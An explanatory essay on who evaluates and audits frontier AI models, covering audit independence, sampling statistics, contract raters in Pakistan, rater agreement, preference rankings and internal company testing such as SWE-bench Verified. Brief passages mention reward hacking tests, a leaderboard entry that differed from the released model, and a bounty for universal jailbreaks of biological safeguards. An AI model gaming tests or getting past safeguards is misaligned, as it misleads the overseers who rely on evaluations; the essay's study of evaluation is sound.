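# Who evaluates and audits frontier AI models, from contract workers in Pakistan to company staff and outside auditors

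## What model evaluation and auditing are, and who does them

AI model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. AI auditing means checking an AI company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The two overlap, and people in the field use the words loosely. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. The people who evaluate and audit them include contract workers who grade a model's answers, the developer's own engineers, researchers at non-profit groups, accounting firms and government scientists, and who employs them affects how much readers can conclude from their findings.

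### Models, tests and system cards

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its results on a broad set of capability tests are no more than a year behind the best model's. A model therefore loses frontier status once newer ones are far enough ahead. They define the frontier by capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability relates more directly to risk.

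An evaluation is any test, or set of tests, that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers and outsiders run evaluations before and after a model's release. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so anyone can compare two models on the same tasks. Sometimes a rater, a person paid to judge answers against written instructions, does the scoring. In automated tests, another language model often does it instead, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. If a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data, the model's score goes up without the model getting any better.

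Red teamers work without a fixed list, trying to make the model behave badly so that the developer can find and fix its faults. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order, which defined red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

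Developers report much of this testing in a system card, which they write themselves and publish with the model. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose whether third-party evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy this requirement.

### How an audit differs from a test

ISO 19011, the international standard for auditing management systems, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria, as quoted in *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained* from ANSI, the American standards body. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. A score alone doesn't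 meet this requirement, and many so-called AI audits would fail it.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps people who ask for dangerous instructions. A rater reads 200 of the model's answers, marks each one safe or unsafe, and finds them all safe. That is an evaluation. Even if the rater made no mistakes, an auditor would want to know whether those 200 answers were the right ones to check, whether the company reported the score truthfully, and whether it acted on the result.

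Whether the 200 were the right ones is partly a matter of coverage. Polite requests in English give little evidence about hostile requests in Urdu. It is also partly arithmetic. If the model gives an unsafe answer once in every 50 requests, a clean run of 200 has less than a 2% chance of happening, so the clean run is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If the model slips once in every 1,000 requests, a clean run happens about 82% of the time and the rater has learned almost nothing. (Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes roughly 3,000 clean answers.)

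Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, generalises this. A benchmark of modest size can certify a category of behaviour to a stated standard above a certain harm rate, but no passive benchmark of feasible size can do so below it. This threshold falls as 1/n, where n is the number of tests, so ruling out a harm half as common takes about twice as many tests. The result assumes the tests are roughly independent, so 200 rewordings of one question count as far fewer than 200 tests. Kaur extends the bound to red teaming, where what matters is whether the procedure would give noticeably different results on a safe model and an unsafe one, not how many attacks succeed. For rare but severe harms, an auditor therefore probably needs evidence beyond the score, such as the safeguards around the model.

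A company's test results can mislead even when every number is accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different version to the public. In such cases, the auditor's job is to compare the model the company tested with the one it released, and to find out how many test runs it left out.

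Auditors can also check what a company did after a model was evaluated. Many developers have published safety frameworks built from if-then promises. For example, a developer may promise tighter security and closer monitoring if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. A rater can't see whether the developer kept that promise. Someone has to read internal records, question staff and test the controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that outside checks on whether companies keep to their frameworks remained limited, partly because no standardised external audits existed.

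Audits range in depth from a review of documents the company supplies to an investigation that could catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels so that readers can tell how deep an audit is.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors traditionally classify themselves by their relation to the organisation they examine. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, gives the version that best fits AI companies. In it, the developer's own staff do first-party audits. Contractors to the developer, including the big accounting firms and specialist audit companies, do second-party audits. Independent organisations with no contract with the developer do third-party audits. The same categories apply to testing. An engineer who tests the company's own model is a first party, a rater or consultant hired by the company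 is a second party, and a regulator or a university group with its own funding is a third party.

Most of the work is first-party. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage risk assessment in which developers' internal teams assess what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate, with third parties as a complement. In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA favoured a mix of internal and independent evaluation, since internal assessments catch problems, build skill inside the company and give outsiders something to verify. Brundage and colleagues see problems with relying on either group, because a company's statements may draw on deep inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often can't see enough to judge the risk.

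Sources use these labels differently, however. In ordinary auditing, a second-party audit usually means a customer checking its supplier, which is how ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) uses the term. A customer has a strong incentive to be strict because it has to use the product, whereas a contractor paid by an AI developer to examine that developer has nearly the opposite incentive. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second party" to a different team inside the same organisation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead distinguishes between internal auditors, external auditors (whom the company hires) and third-party auditors (whom it doesn't). Anyone who reads that a model has passed a "third-party audit" should therefore check who hired the auditor.

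The rule that a third party has no contract with the developer is also too strict for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically do it through individually negotiated contracts. Under a literal reading of the rule, a non-profit research group would stop being a third party when it signed a confidentiality agreement, at about the time it gained the access it needs to find anything important. A more workable test is whether the outsider has any stake in the result beyond doing the assessment well, such as shares in the company or a consulting business that depends on the developer's goodwill.

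People disagree about whether the fee for the assessment counts as such a stake. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that some people would call a hired consultant a third party, while others would not consider the work external at all, given who pays for it. Raji and colleagues take this as a reason to examine the specific arrangement rather than rely on the label.

### Employer and location

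An evaluator can work far from an AI developer and still depend on it. For example, a rater in Lahore and an engineer in San Francisco may both depend on the same developer. The rater grades answers for a data vendor (a company that recruits raters and sells their work to AI developers), and the engineer writes tests as the developer's employee. The rater loses the work if the developer stops buying from the vendor, and the engineer may put a bonus or promotion at risk by reporting findings that delay a launch.

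A university researcher in Lahore who tests the public version of a developer's model on a grant from another source is a third party. So, arguably, is someone from an outside organisation who works inside the developer's building, an arrangement that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls an embedded assessment. Location still matters indirectly, because it affects which languages a tester can judge, what other jobs are available, and what legal protection a worker has after reporting something unwelcome.

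### Five questions for judging an arrangement

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care. They looked at features including auditor independence, access, professional standards and what happens after the audit. For frontier AI, most of these features can be reduced to four questions about power and one about skill.

At present, developers mostly choose who evaluates their models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, attribute this to frontier companies holding the data, logs and model access that a test needs, which lets them largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what comes out. A company doesn't have to pressure evaluators, because it can decline to invite back one whose last report was harsh.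 *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists possible remedies, such as having the government select the auditor or putting an intermediary body between the developer and the auditor.

*Who pays?* Salaries, shares, contracts and hoped-for jobs can all create a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour one finding. Whoever pays for an evaluation often chooses the evaluator too, but the two roles can be separate. Kalkar and colleagues point to Britain's financial regulator, which can require an independent expert review of a firm and make the firm bear the cost. Even a developer that pays nothing may set conditions on what the evaluator can report.

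Evaluators have different levels of access to the models they test. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the model's intermediate reasoning. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). Charnock and colleagues report that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Evaluators can learn a good deal about a model this way, but little about how the company uses and monitors it internally.

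Other industries do better on this point, since every audit system surveyed by Raji and colleagues had some mechanism for obtaining confidential information. Illinois has now written such a mechanism into law for AI. From 2028, large frontier developers must retain an independent auditor every year and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

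Developers reasonably object that every extra person with access is another route for theft or leaks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the right balance between access and security as unresolved. Kalkar and colleagues offer a sensible partial answer, which is to let evaluators return a finding of "insufficient evidence" so that a company gains nothing by withholding material.

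Charnock and colleagues describe several options for publishing a review, from releasing nothing, to confirming only that it took place, to releasing a summary or a detailed report. They would give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the cuts affect the conclusions. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a security hole helps attackers. A general veto does much more harm than it may seem to, because it also makes favourable reports less credible when outsiders can't tell how many unfavourable ones the company withheld.

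*Is the evaluator competent?* An evaluator could do well on the other four questions and still find little. Raji and colleagues give an example from facial recognition. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested vendors' systems but didn't measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. For years, it missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST was a government body with access to the systems, but an outside group's audit had to show why it should compare results across demographic groups.

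The Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the frontier companies' own staff and the evaluators they contract. A strict ban on past ties would therefore exclude many qualified people. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor in either direction, though even a modest waiting period will reduce the number of auditors available.

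## Evaluation work done by contract workers in Pakistan

Many AI test scores start with a contract worker reading a model's answer and marking it. Some of these workers almost certainly live in Pakistan, which supplied 15.1% of the world's online freelancers in 2024, behind only India and Bangladesh, according to Oxford University figures reported in the newspaper Dawn. There appears to be no published count of how many workers in Pakistan evaluate AI models. The evidence consists of job advertisements, a few research papers that describe their raters, and press reports mostly about other kinds of work.

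Labellers, content moderators and evaluators do different jobs, though the press often treats them as one. Labellers prepare the material a model learns from, for example by drawing boxes around cars in photographs. Content moderators decide whether posts by human users break a platform's rules. Evaluators judge what a trained model produces, and only their work gives direct evidence about how the model behaves. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, places evaluation after training, when workers check a model's output for accuracy, safety and coherence.

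Contract workers in Pakistan do data labelling, content moderation and model evaluation. Spark AI's *AI Data Annotator Data Labeler* (2026) advertises a full-time labelling job in Lahore. Muffett's *Pakistani content moderators are exhausted and stuck* quotes a 2024 report by the news site Rest of World on TikTok moderators in Pakistan who had wanted technology careers and felt stuck. Evaluation is the least documented of the three jobs. It is also hard to separate from training, because developers can use the same ranking of two answers to measure a model or to improve it, and a rater often can't tell which.

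### From the developer to the rater

Developers rarely hire raters themselves and instead buy the work from data vendors. Some vendors are outsourcing firms with their own staff or contractors, while others are online platforms that split projects into small tasks for a large pool of freelancers. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 such companies. The number is probably higher, since Silva used only public sources, and Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

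The developer has most of the power in this chain. According to Silva, a single client can provide between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client usually has several vendors to choose from. Google accounted for about 30% of the vendor Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, citing efficiency. A year earlier, US-based workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Raters several steps down the chain can lose their work for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ratings.

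No public document seems to show that a named group of raters in Pakistan worked for a named frontier developer. The closest evidence concerns Scale AI, a US vendor whose past or present customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Scale's subsidiary Remotasks used workers in Pakistan until March 2024. It is therefore plausible that people in Pakistan worked on frontier models, but this evidence doesn't show which tasks they did.

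### What the advertisements offer

A listing on iWork4Sindh, a job portal that carries the name of the Sindh provincial government's information department, gives the clearest description of evaluation work aimed at Pakistan. The listing gives its location as Karachi and seeks contractors to evaluate a model for an unnamed "leading AI lab". They would write realistic questions in finance, law, medicine or accounting, check the answers for invented facts and references, score and rank several answers against a rubric (a written scoring guide), and justify each score with specific evidence. The work calls for a master's degree and about 20 hours a week, and projects can be "extended, shortened, or concluded early".

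The listing's official setting makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. Someone probably copied it from another site, since it includes leftover text offering a free trial of a premium job-search account, and a field for the job's duties describes managing eBook projects. It shows what kind of work people in Karachi saw advertised, but not that anyone there got the job.

Welo Data, a vendor, is recruiting people in Pakistan or India with native or near-native Urdu to do annotation, evaluation and prompt writing. Its advertisement, *Shape the Future of AI*, lists Islamabad as one location. Welo Data also sells red teaming and the ranking of model outputs to its clients. The advertisement is for a talent pool rather than a particular project, and it doesn't state the pay or promise a minimum amount of work.

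Dawn reports that 42% of Pakistan's online freelancers work in software and technology, which makes software engineers plausible candidates for evaluation work. Turing, a US company that supplies evaluation and training data to AI labs, advertises for engineers to check AI-generated code, reproduce bugs and write scoring rubrics. The contract lasts one month and offers no paid or medical leave. It requires at least 20 hours a week, with four hours a day that overlap with Pacific time. Morning in California starts at about 10 p.m. in Lahore. Pakistani engineers may well do this work for Turing, but the advertisement names no country and there appears to be no published account of them doing so.

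### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to compare two versions of a model on health questions in Urdu. The developer writes the instructions or approves a vendor's draft. The instructions define an unsafe answer, explain each point on the rating scale and give a few worked examples. The vendor then recruits raters, tests them and opens a queue of tasks.

In the first task, a rater in Multan compares two answers to a parent who has asked in Urdu whether to give a feverish three-year-old half an adult paracetamol tablet. Answer A is yes, in warm and fluent Urdu. Answer B is in stiff, bookish Urdu, but it includes a question about the child's weight and a warning that tablets come in different strengths. The rater gives A 5 out of 5 for language and 2 for safety, and gives B 3 for language and 5 for safety. The rater prefers B overall and writes two sentences explaining that A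 recommended a dose without knowing the child's weight.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests models on questions with pictures in six Asian countries, including Pakistan. Raters look at the question and picture, read the answer, complete a quality checklist, judge safety, and then judge whether the answer is culturally appropriate. They can choose "unsure" but must explain why. For a bad answer, they also rate severity from 1 to 5. Three people rate each answer and the majority sets the label, so a two-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous verdict.

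Projects then check the quality of the work. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of websites' restrictions on AI training, describes an unusually careful process, with daily check-ins, a review after every 100 to 200 annotations, and feedback to the workers. Eight of its 14 crowdworkers were in Pakistan, although they were classifying documents rather than judging a model. Other projects do most of their checking when they select workers. For *Alif* (2025), an Urdu language model, 98 applicants attempted a test in which they corrected a faulty Urdu passage and 50 translated instructions, and the project shortlisted 20.

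Payment often depends on the work passing a quality check. Several advertisements on OpenTrain AI's *Remote AI training and data labeling jobs in Pakistan* offer pay only for tasks that meet the project's specifications. This can make an advertised rate misleading. A task that takes 20 minutes and pays $3 works out to $9 an hour. But a rater who completes six tasks, has one rejected and spends half an hour waiting for work earns $15 for two and a half hours, or $6 an hour.

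### How far raters agree

Before anyone turns ratings into a score, it helps to know whether a second rater would have given the same ones. Simple percentage agreement exaggerates this, because two people who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 answers:

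| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 40 | 10 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 10 | 40 |

The raters agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each rater calls half the answers safe. If they chose at random, both would say "safe" a quarter of the time and both would say "unsafe" another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the raters achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

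Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one label is much more common than the other, as "safe" usually is in safety testing. Suppose both raters call 90 of 100 answers safe and 10 unsafe, and they agree on 85 of the safe ones and 5 of the unsafe ones. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only about 0.44. *Pak3H* (2026), an Urdu benchmark for Pakistan, reports agreement among its annotators of between 0.39 and 0.46 on a related statistic, and warns that one dominant category may have lowered the figures.

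Agreement in Urdu work depends heavily on what people are judging. In *UrBLiMP* (2025), 17 native speakers judged the grammar of Urdu sentences and reached 0.89. In *Multilingual in Name Only* (2026), native speakers marked errors in Urdu stories set in Pakistan that three AI models had written, and reached 0.81. Safety and cultural appropriateness are harder. Parrish and colleagues put agreement for Pakistan, India and Taiwan between 0.35 and 0.65. (These studies use different versions of the statistic, so small gaps between them mean little.)

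A low agreement figure can mean careless raters, vague instructions or a real difference of opinion among Pakistanis about what counts as disrespectful, and the statistic alone can't show which. In Pluralis, each country had a team of three volunteers. The Bangladeshi raters agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 or above, on questions that overlapped noticeably with Pakistan's, so I would guess that differences between the teams explain part of the gap. The Pakistani team deliberately included people of different ages, educations and professions, which probably lowered agreement but gave a fairer picture of the country.

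High agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. Two raters with the same misleading instruction will make the same mistake.

Developers and researchers also use human ratings to decide whether an AI judge can take over the rating. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 model outputs, 5% of the total. The AI judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.64, close to the value in the worked example above. A small group of people can therefore affect tens of thousands of ratings they never see.

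### From preferences to a ranking

When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, someone has to convert a pile of wins and losses into a ranking. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a positive number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If raters prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, A must be three times as strong as B, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If they prefer B to C two times out of three, B is twice as strong as C. Setting C's strength at 1 gives B a strength of 2 and A a strength of 6. The formula then predicts that A will beat C in 6 out of 7 comparisons, or about 86%, even if no rater has compared them. Real results are rarely this consistent, so software looks for the strengths that make all the observed wins and losses most likely.

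Uncertainty in the ratings makes the ranking uncertain too. If the 75% came from 100 independent comparisons, the true preference rate could reasonably be between about 67% and 83%, and A could be two to five times as strong as B.

A ranking also shows only relative strength. If all three models give dangerous medical advice, one of them still comes first. Pooling the results can also hide what a developer hired local raters to find out. Suppose raters elsewhere make 900 comparisons and prefer A 60% of the time, while Urdu speakers in Pakistan make 100 and prefer A only 20% of the time. A wins 560 of the 1,000 comparisons and ranks first. Even though nobody falsified anything, the ranking doesn't show that the Pakistani raters strongly preferred B. A simple fix is to publish separate results for each language and country.

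### What is documented in Pakistan

The best-documented case of people evaluating AI models for Pakistan is Pluralis, a benchmark with 200 Pakistani questions, each in English and Urdu. Three volunteers rated the models' answers, including Faiza Khan Khattak, one of the paper's authors. Parrish and colleagues chose the volunteers for their Urdu and their familiarity with Pakistani culture, but living in Pakistan was not a stated criterion. The volunteers received training and slides with examples, had about a week for the work, and could withdraw at any time.

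This familiarity matters for questions such as one from Pakistan that pairs a picture of a banana with the text "Should I eat THIS when I have a cough?" One model replied that a banana was perfectly fine and might even help. Many people in Pakistan believe that bananas make a cough worse, and the benchmark lists the exchange as a failure to connect the item, the situation and the place. A doctor might well agree with the model, which is partly why Pluralis treats safety and cultural appropriateness as separate judgements. A foreign rater would probably not notice that the reply raised a cultural issue.

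Paid workers have also helped to build tests. For *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of school-style questions, 17 paid annotators who knew the Pakistani curriculum verified the correct answers. An error in the answer key would affect the score of every model tested on the benchmark. These are research projects, so they don't show how frontier developers test their own models before release.

The two best-known press stories about AI work in Pakistan concern labelling and training data. In 2023 WIRED reported on a teenager in Burewala, a city in Punjab. According to Business Insider's *This report on teens having to view horrific material to train AI* (2023), he was 15 and earned $1 to $2 an hour after school helping to prepare data on a crowdsourcing site. The case is good evidence of weak age checks on at least one platform, but it does not show who evaluates frontier models.

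In March 2024 the Remotasks platform cut off workers in Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria, according to Gold's article in Computerworld, which drew on Rest of World's reporting. Many found out when they tried to log in and saw a notice that the company could not "provide service in your location". A company spokesperson attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols" and the lack of warning to an administrative error. Many workers had relied on Remotasks for their main income.

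Khan (2025), in *Pakistan's invisible AI workforce*, gives a much darker account of the industry. He describes an unnamed man in Lahore who tags violent images at 2 a.m. for Rs350 an hour, without a contract or psychological support, and he calls the system digital colonialism. The article is an opinion piece by a lawyer arguing for regulation, and it describes labelling rather than evaluation. It shows what critics object to, but not how common such conditions are.

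Pakistani researchers can also apply to attack a current frontier model for money. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's private biosafety bounty was open to applicants from the country, with a top reward of $50,000. To win it, a researcher must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past the model's biological safeguards across a fixed set of questions. OpenAI selects the participants, sets the questions and requires a secrecy agreement before granting access. This red teaming is much closer to safety work than most rating jobs are, but there is no public sign yet that anyone in Pakistan has taken part.

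There also appears to be no public record of a safety audit of a frontier model carried out in Pakistan. A missing record is weak evidence that no ordinary evaluation took place, because contracts keep that work secret. It is somewhat stronger evidence that no audit took place, because audits normally end in a conclusion for outsiders to read.

### Pay and job security

The first argument in favour of this work is pay. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, cites a legal minimum wage in Pakistan of Rs37,000 a month in late 2024 and living-wage estimates of Rs47,416 to Rs75,321. For a 208-hour working month, the minimum is about Rs178 an hour. *Alif* paid its annotators Rs1,000 an hour, which the paper describes as four times the minimum wage, though by this arithmetic it's more than five. At that rate, about 75 hours of work would reach the upper living-wage estimate. Even the Burewala teenager's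 $1 an hour was above the legal minimum, which is partly why people take such jobs.

Advertised rates for specialists are far higher. In November 2026, OpenTrain AI listed 721 roles open to applicants in Pakistan, with advertised pay for evaluation work ranging from $50 an hour to $285 an hour for cardiologists who review medical answers. But applicants in Pakistan compete for most of these roles with people in dozens of other countries, and the listings don't show what anyone in Pakistan has earned. High rates can also come with very little work. *Consent in Crisis* paid about $25 to $30 an hour, but its workers received an average of $498 each, the equivalent of 17 to 20 hours of work.

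Evidence from other countries suggests that insecurity is the bigger problem. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) examined Mindrift, a platform that pays freelancers for each task they complete accurately. Between March and July 2025, Mindrift posted more than 5,770 advertisements under 238 distinct titles, while workers described waiting weeks or months for a task. A Nigerian worker spent nearly three months on tests and another month waiting for work. The platform later blocked her account with about $140 in it and never told her which rule she had broken. Mindrift said that the supply of tasks rises and falls with demand and that it needs a large pool of workers because most work only a few hours a week.

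Remotasks's contract terms gave it similar powers. A Business & Human Rights Resource Centre account of its work in the Philippines quotes terms that let it withhold payment, remove freelancers from projects or deactivate their accounts for work it considered inaccurate. Scale AI disputes the general picture. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report that Dawn carried in October 2025, the company said it pays at least the local minimum wage, warns workers before sensitive tasks and lets them stop at any time. The same report quotes workers in Kenya and Colombia who describe long hours and a few cents per task. Both accounts could be true of different projects, and outsiders can't settle the question without access to payment records.

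Some vendors offer better terms. Parrish and colleagues report that Welo Data, the company advertising in Islamabad, requires workers to opt in to sensitive content, lets them withdraw without consequence and provides confidential support around the clock. Their description covers raters in other countries, because those in Pakistan were volunteers, but these protections would not be difficult to extend to workers in Pakistan.

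Legal protection may also improve. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the International Labour Organization adopted a treaty on platform work in June 2026. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. Radio Pakistan's *Salik urges labour protection for Pakistan's freelance, digital workforce* (2026) reports that in October the responsible minister called for adequate protection for freelance and digital workers, a statement of intent that does not change the law.

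### Who is behind the account

A test that relies on local knowledge needs raters who have it, but some people work through accounts registered in other countries. Platforms pay different rates in different countries, which creates a market in accounts. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as buyers and sellers and found people trading access to Outlier, another Scale AI platform. One seller wanted $70 for a European account. In other deals, the account holder lets someone in a poorer country do the work and splits the pay, using software that makes the connection look local. One Kenyan manager said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

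The evidence comes from Kenya and India, so it doesn't show account trading in Pakistan. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity, looks for fraud in real time and deactivates suspicious accounts. One worker in Germany told the reporters that bans had become more frequent.

Buying and sharing accounts is a labour issue, but it also affects evaluation results. Someone who buys a Canadian account may be an excellent mathematician, but when they rate an answer about Canadian life, the developer will record the rating as a Canadian's. Shared accounts can also distort the statistics. If one person controls two accounts that rate the same answers, the two sets of ratings will agree very well. Kappa will rise and the test will look more reliable, even though there is no independent second rater. The reliability of a vendor's reported kappa therefore depends on its identity checks.

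### Why ratings are evidence for an audit

Raters in Pakistan can be better qualified than anyone at a developer's headquarters to judge an answer in Urdu. They may do very well on competence, the last of the five questions for judging an arrangement, but they do badly on the other four. The developer and the vendor choose the rater, pay for the work and decide which answers appear in the queue. According to GIZ's report, which is based partly on consultations across South Asia, secrecy agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harms. A rater who notices that the hardest questions have disappeared from the queue usually has no right to ask why or to publish the observation.

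The Pluralis volunteers were unpaid, but they had more say than most paid raters. They knew the purpose of the test, and one of them was an author on the paper that reported it. They weren't auditors, though, because the paper doesn't name the models whose answers they judged, so readers can't use their ratings to check a particular company's claims.

An auditor could make good use of such ratings if given access to the records behind them. The auditor would first have a random sample rated again by Urdu speakers whom neither the developer nor the vendor had chosen, without showing them the original verdicts. The auditor would also examine the work that the vendor rejected. Suppose raters mark 100 of 1,000 answers unsafe, and the quality check then discards 30 of the unsafe verdicts and 30 of the 900 safe ones. The reported rate of unsafe answers falls from 10% to about 7.4%, although no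 one has changed a rating. The reviewers may have had good reasons for every rejection, but an auditor can check this only by reading the rejected work and, preferably, talking to the people who did it.

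## Company programmers who test their own company's models

At a frontier developer, employees usually interpret raters' verdicts. They also write many of the automated tests, run them and draft the system card. The company pays them, and their managers often want to release the model they are testing. But employees can examine the model at every stage of training, which outsiders can rarely do.

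### From the first test to the system card

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage assessment. A developer's staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards under the developer's own framework. If it has, the developer adds the safeguards and staff test those too.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The team first looks for a step at which most novices fail. If that step is laboratory technique, the team needs hard questions about lab protocols, because a quiz on textbook biology would reveal little. The team then puts the questions to a version of the model with reduced safeguards, since a refusal wouldn't show whether the model could have answered.

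The team also has to measure what the model can do with good tools. Scores can depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, run code and try again. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a coding benchmark with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A team with one week and a poor scaffold could honestly report that a model falls below a threshold it would cross with better tools.

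If red teamers testing the safeguards make 1,000 attempts to get past a filter and three succeed, someone has to decide whether three is acceptable, because further tests can't determine that.

The people who run the tests don't normally decide whether to release a model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The company's leadership could accept or reject it, and a safety committee of the board could reverse the leadership's decision. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision. Under either policy, an engineer who thought a model too dangerous to release could object but couldn't stop the release alone.

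Companies can also add safeguards before tests show whether a model needs them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold for them. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude 4 You* that a company that might need such safeguards soon needs them now. This seems right to me when a test result is ambiguous, but it still relies on the company to admit the ambiguity.

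Staff then write up the results in the system card. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025) covers tests under the company's catastrophic-risk policy, tests of how the models handle prohibited requests, and tests for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without really doing it. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic corrected the figures for one coding test in September 2025, more than three months after publication and four weeks after it had published the right figures in the card for a later model. A reader who hadn't run the test would have had little chance of noticing the error.

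### SWE-bench Verified and its re-check

Even an automated score depends on many human judgements. SWE-bench is a coding benchmark that outside researchers released in 2023. The model receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, and has to write a fix. The fix must pass two sets of hidden tests, one to check that it works and another to check that it hasn't broken anything else.

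OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety framework as one measure of whether a model could work autonomously. Its staff found that some tasks were close to impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a warning in the exact words the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. Tasks like this lower a model's score and could make the model look safer than it is.

In 2024 OpenAI brought in 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Its own engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants. Three developers then reviewed each task separately, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. OpenAI rejected a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more or flagged another major problem.

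This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI kept 500 of them, including as many of the hardest as it could, and released the set as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original.

OpenAI acknowledged that its rule would reject many good tasks. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 20% of good tasks. A good task survives only if all three reviewers pass it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The rule therefore loses 48.8% of good tasks. In return, it catches more bad ones. If each reviewer spots 70% of the bad tasks, the results for two possible rules are:

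| Rule | Good tasks lost | Bad tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reject after one flag | 48.8% | 2.7% |
| Reject after two flags | 10.4% | 21.6% |

The strict rule makes sense when tasks are plentiful and a bad one does a lot of damage. The figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. With these invented error rates, a 68.3% rejection rate would imply that about 40% of the original tasks were bad, but only about 3% of the surviving ones.

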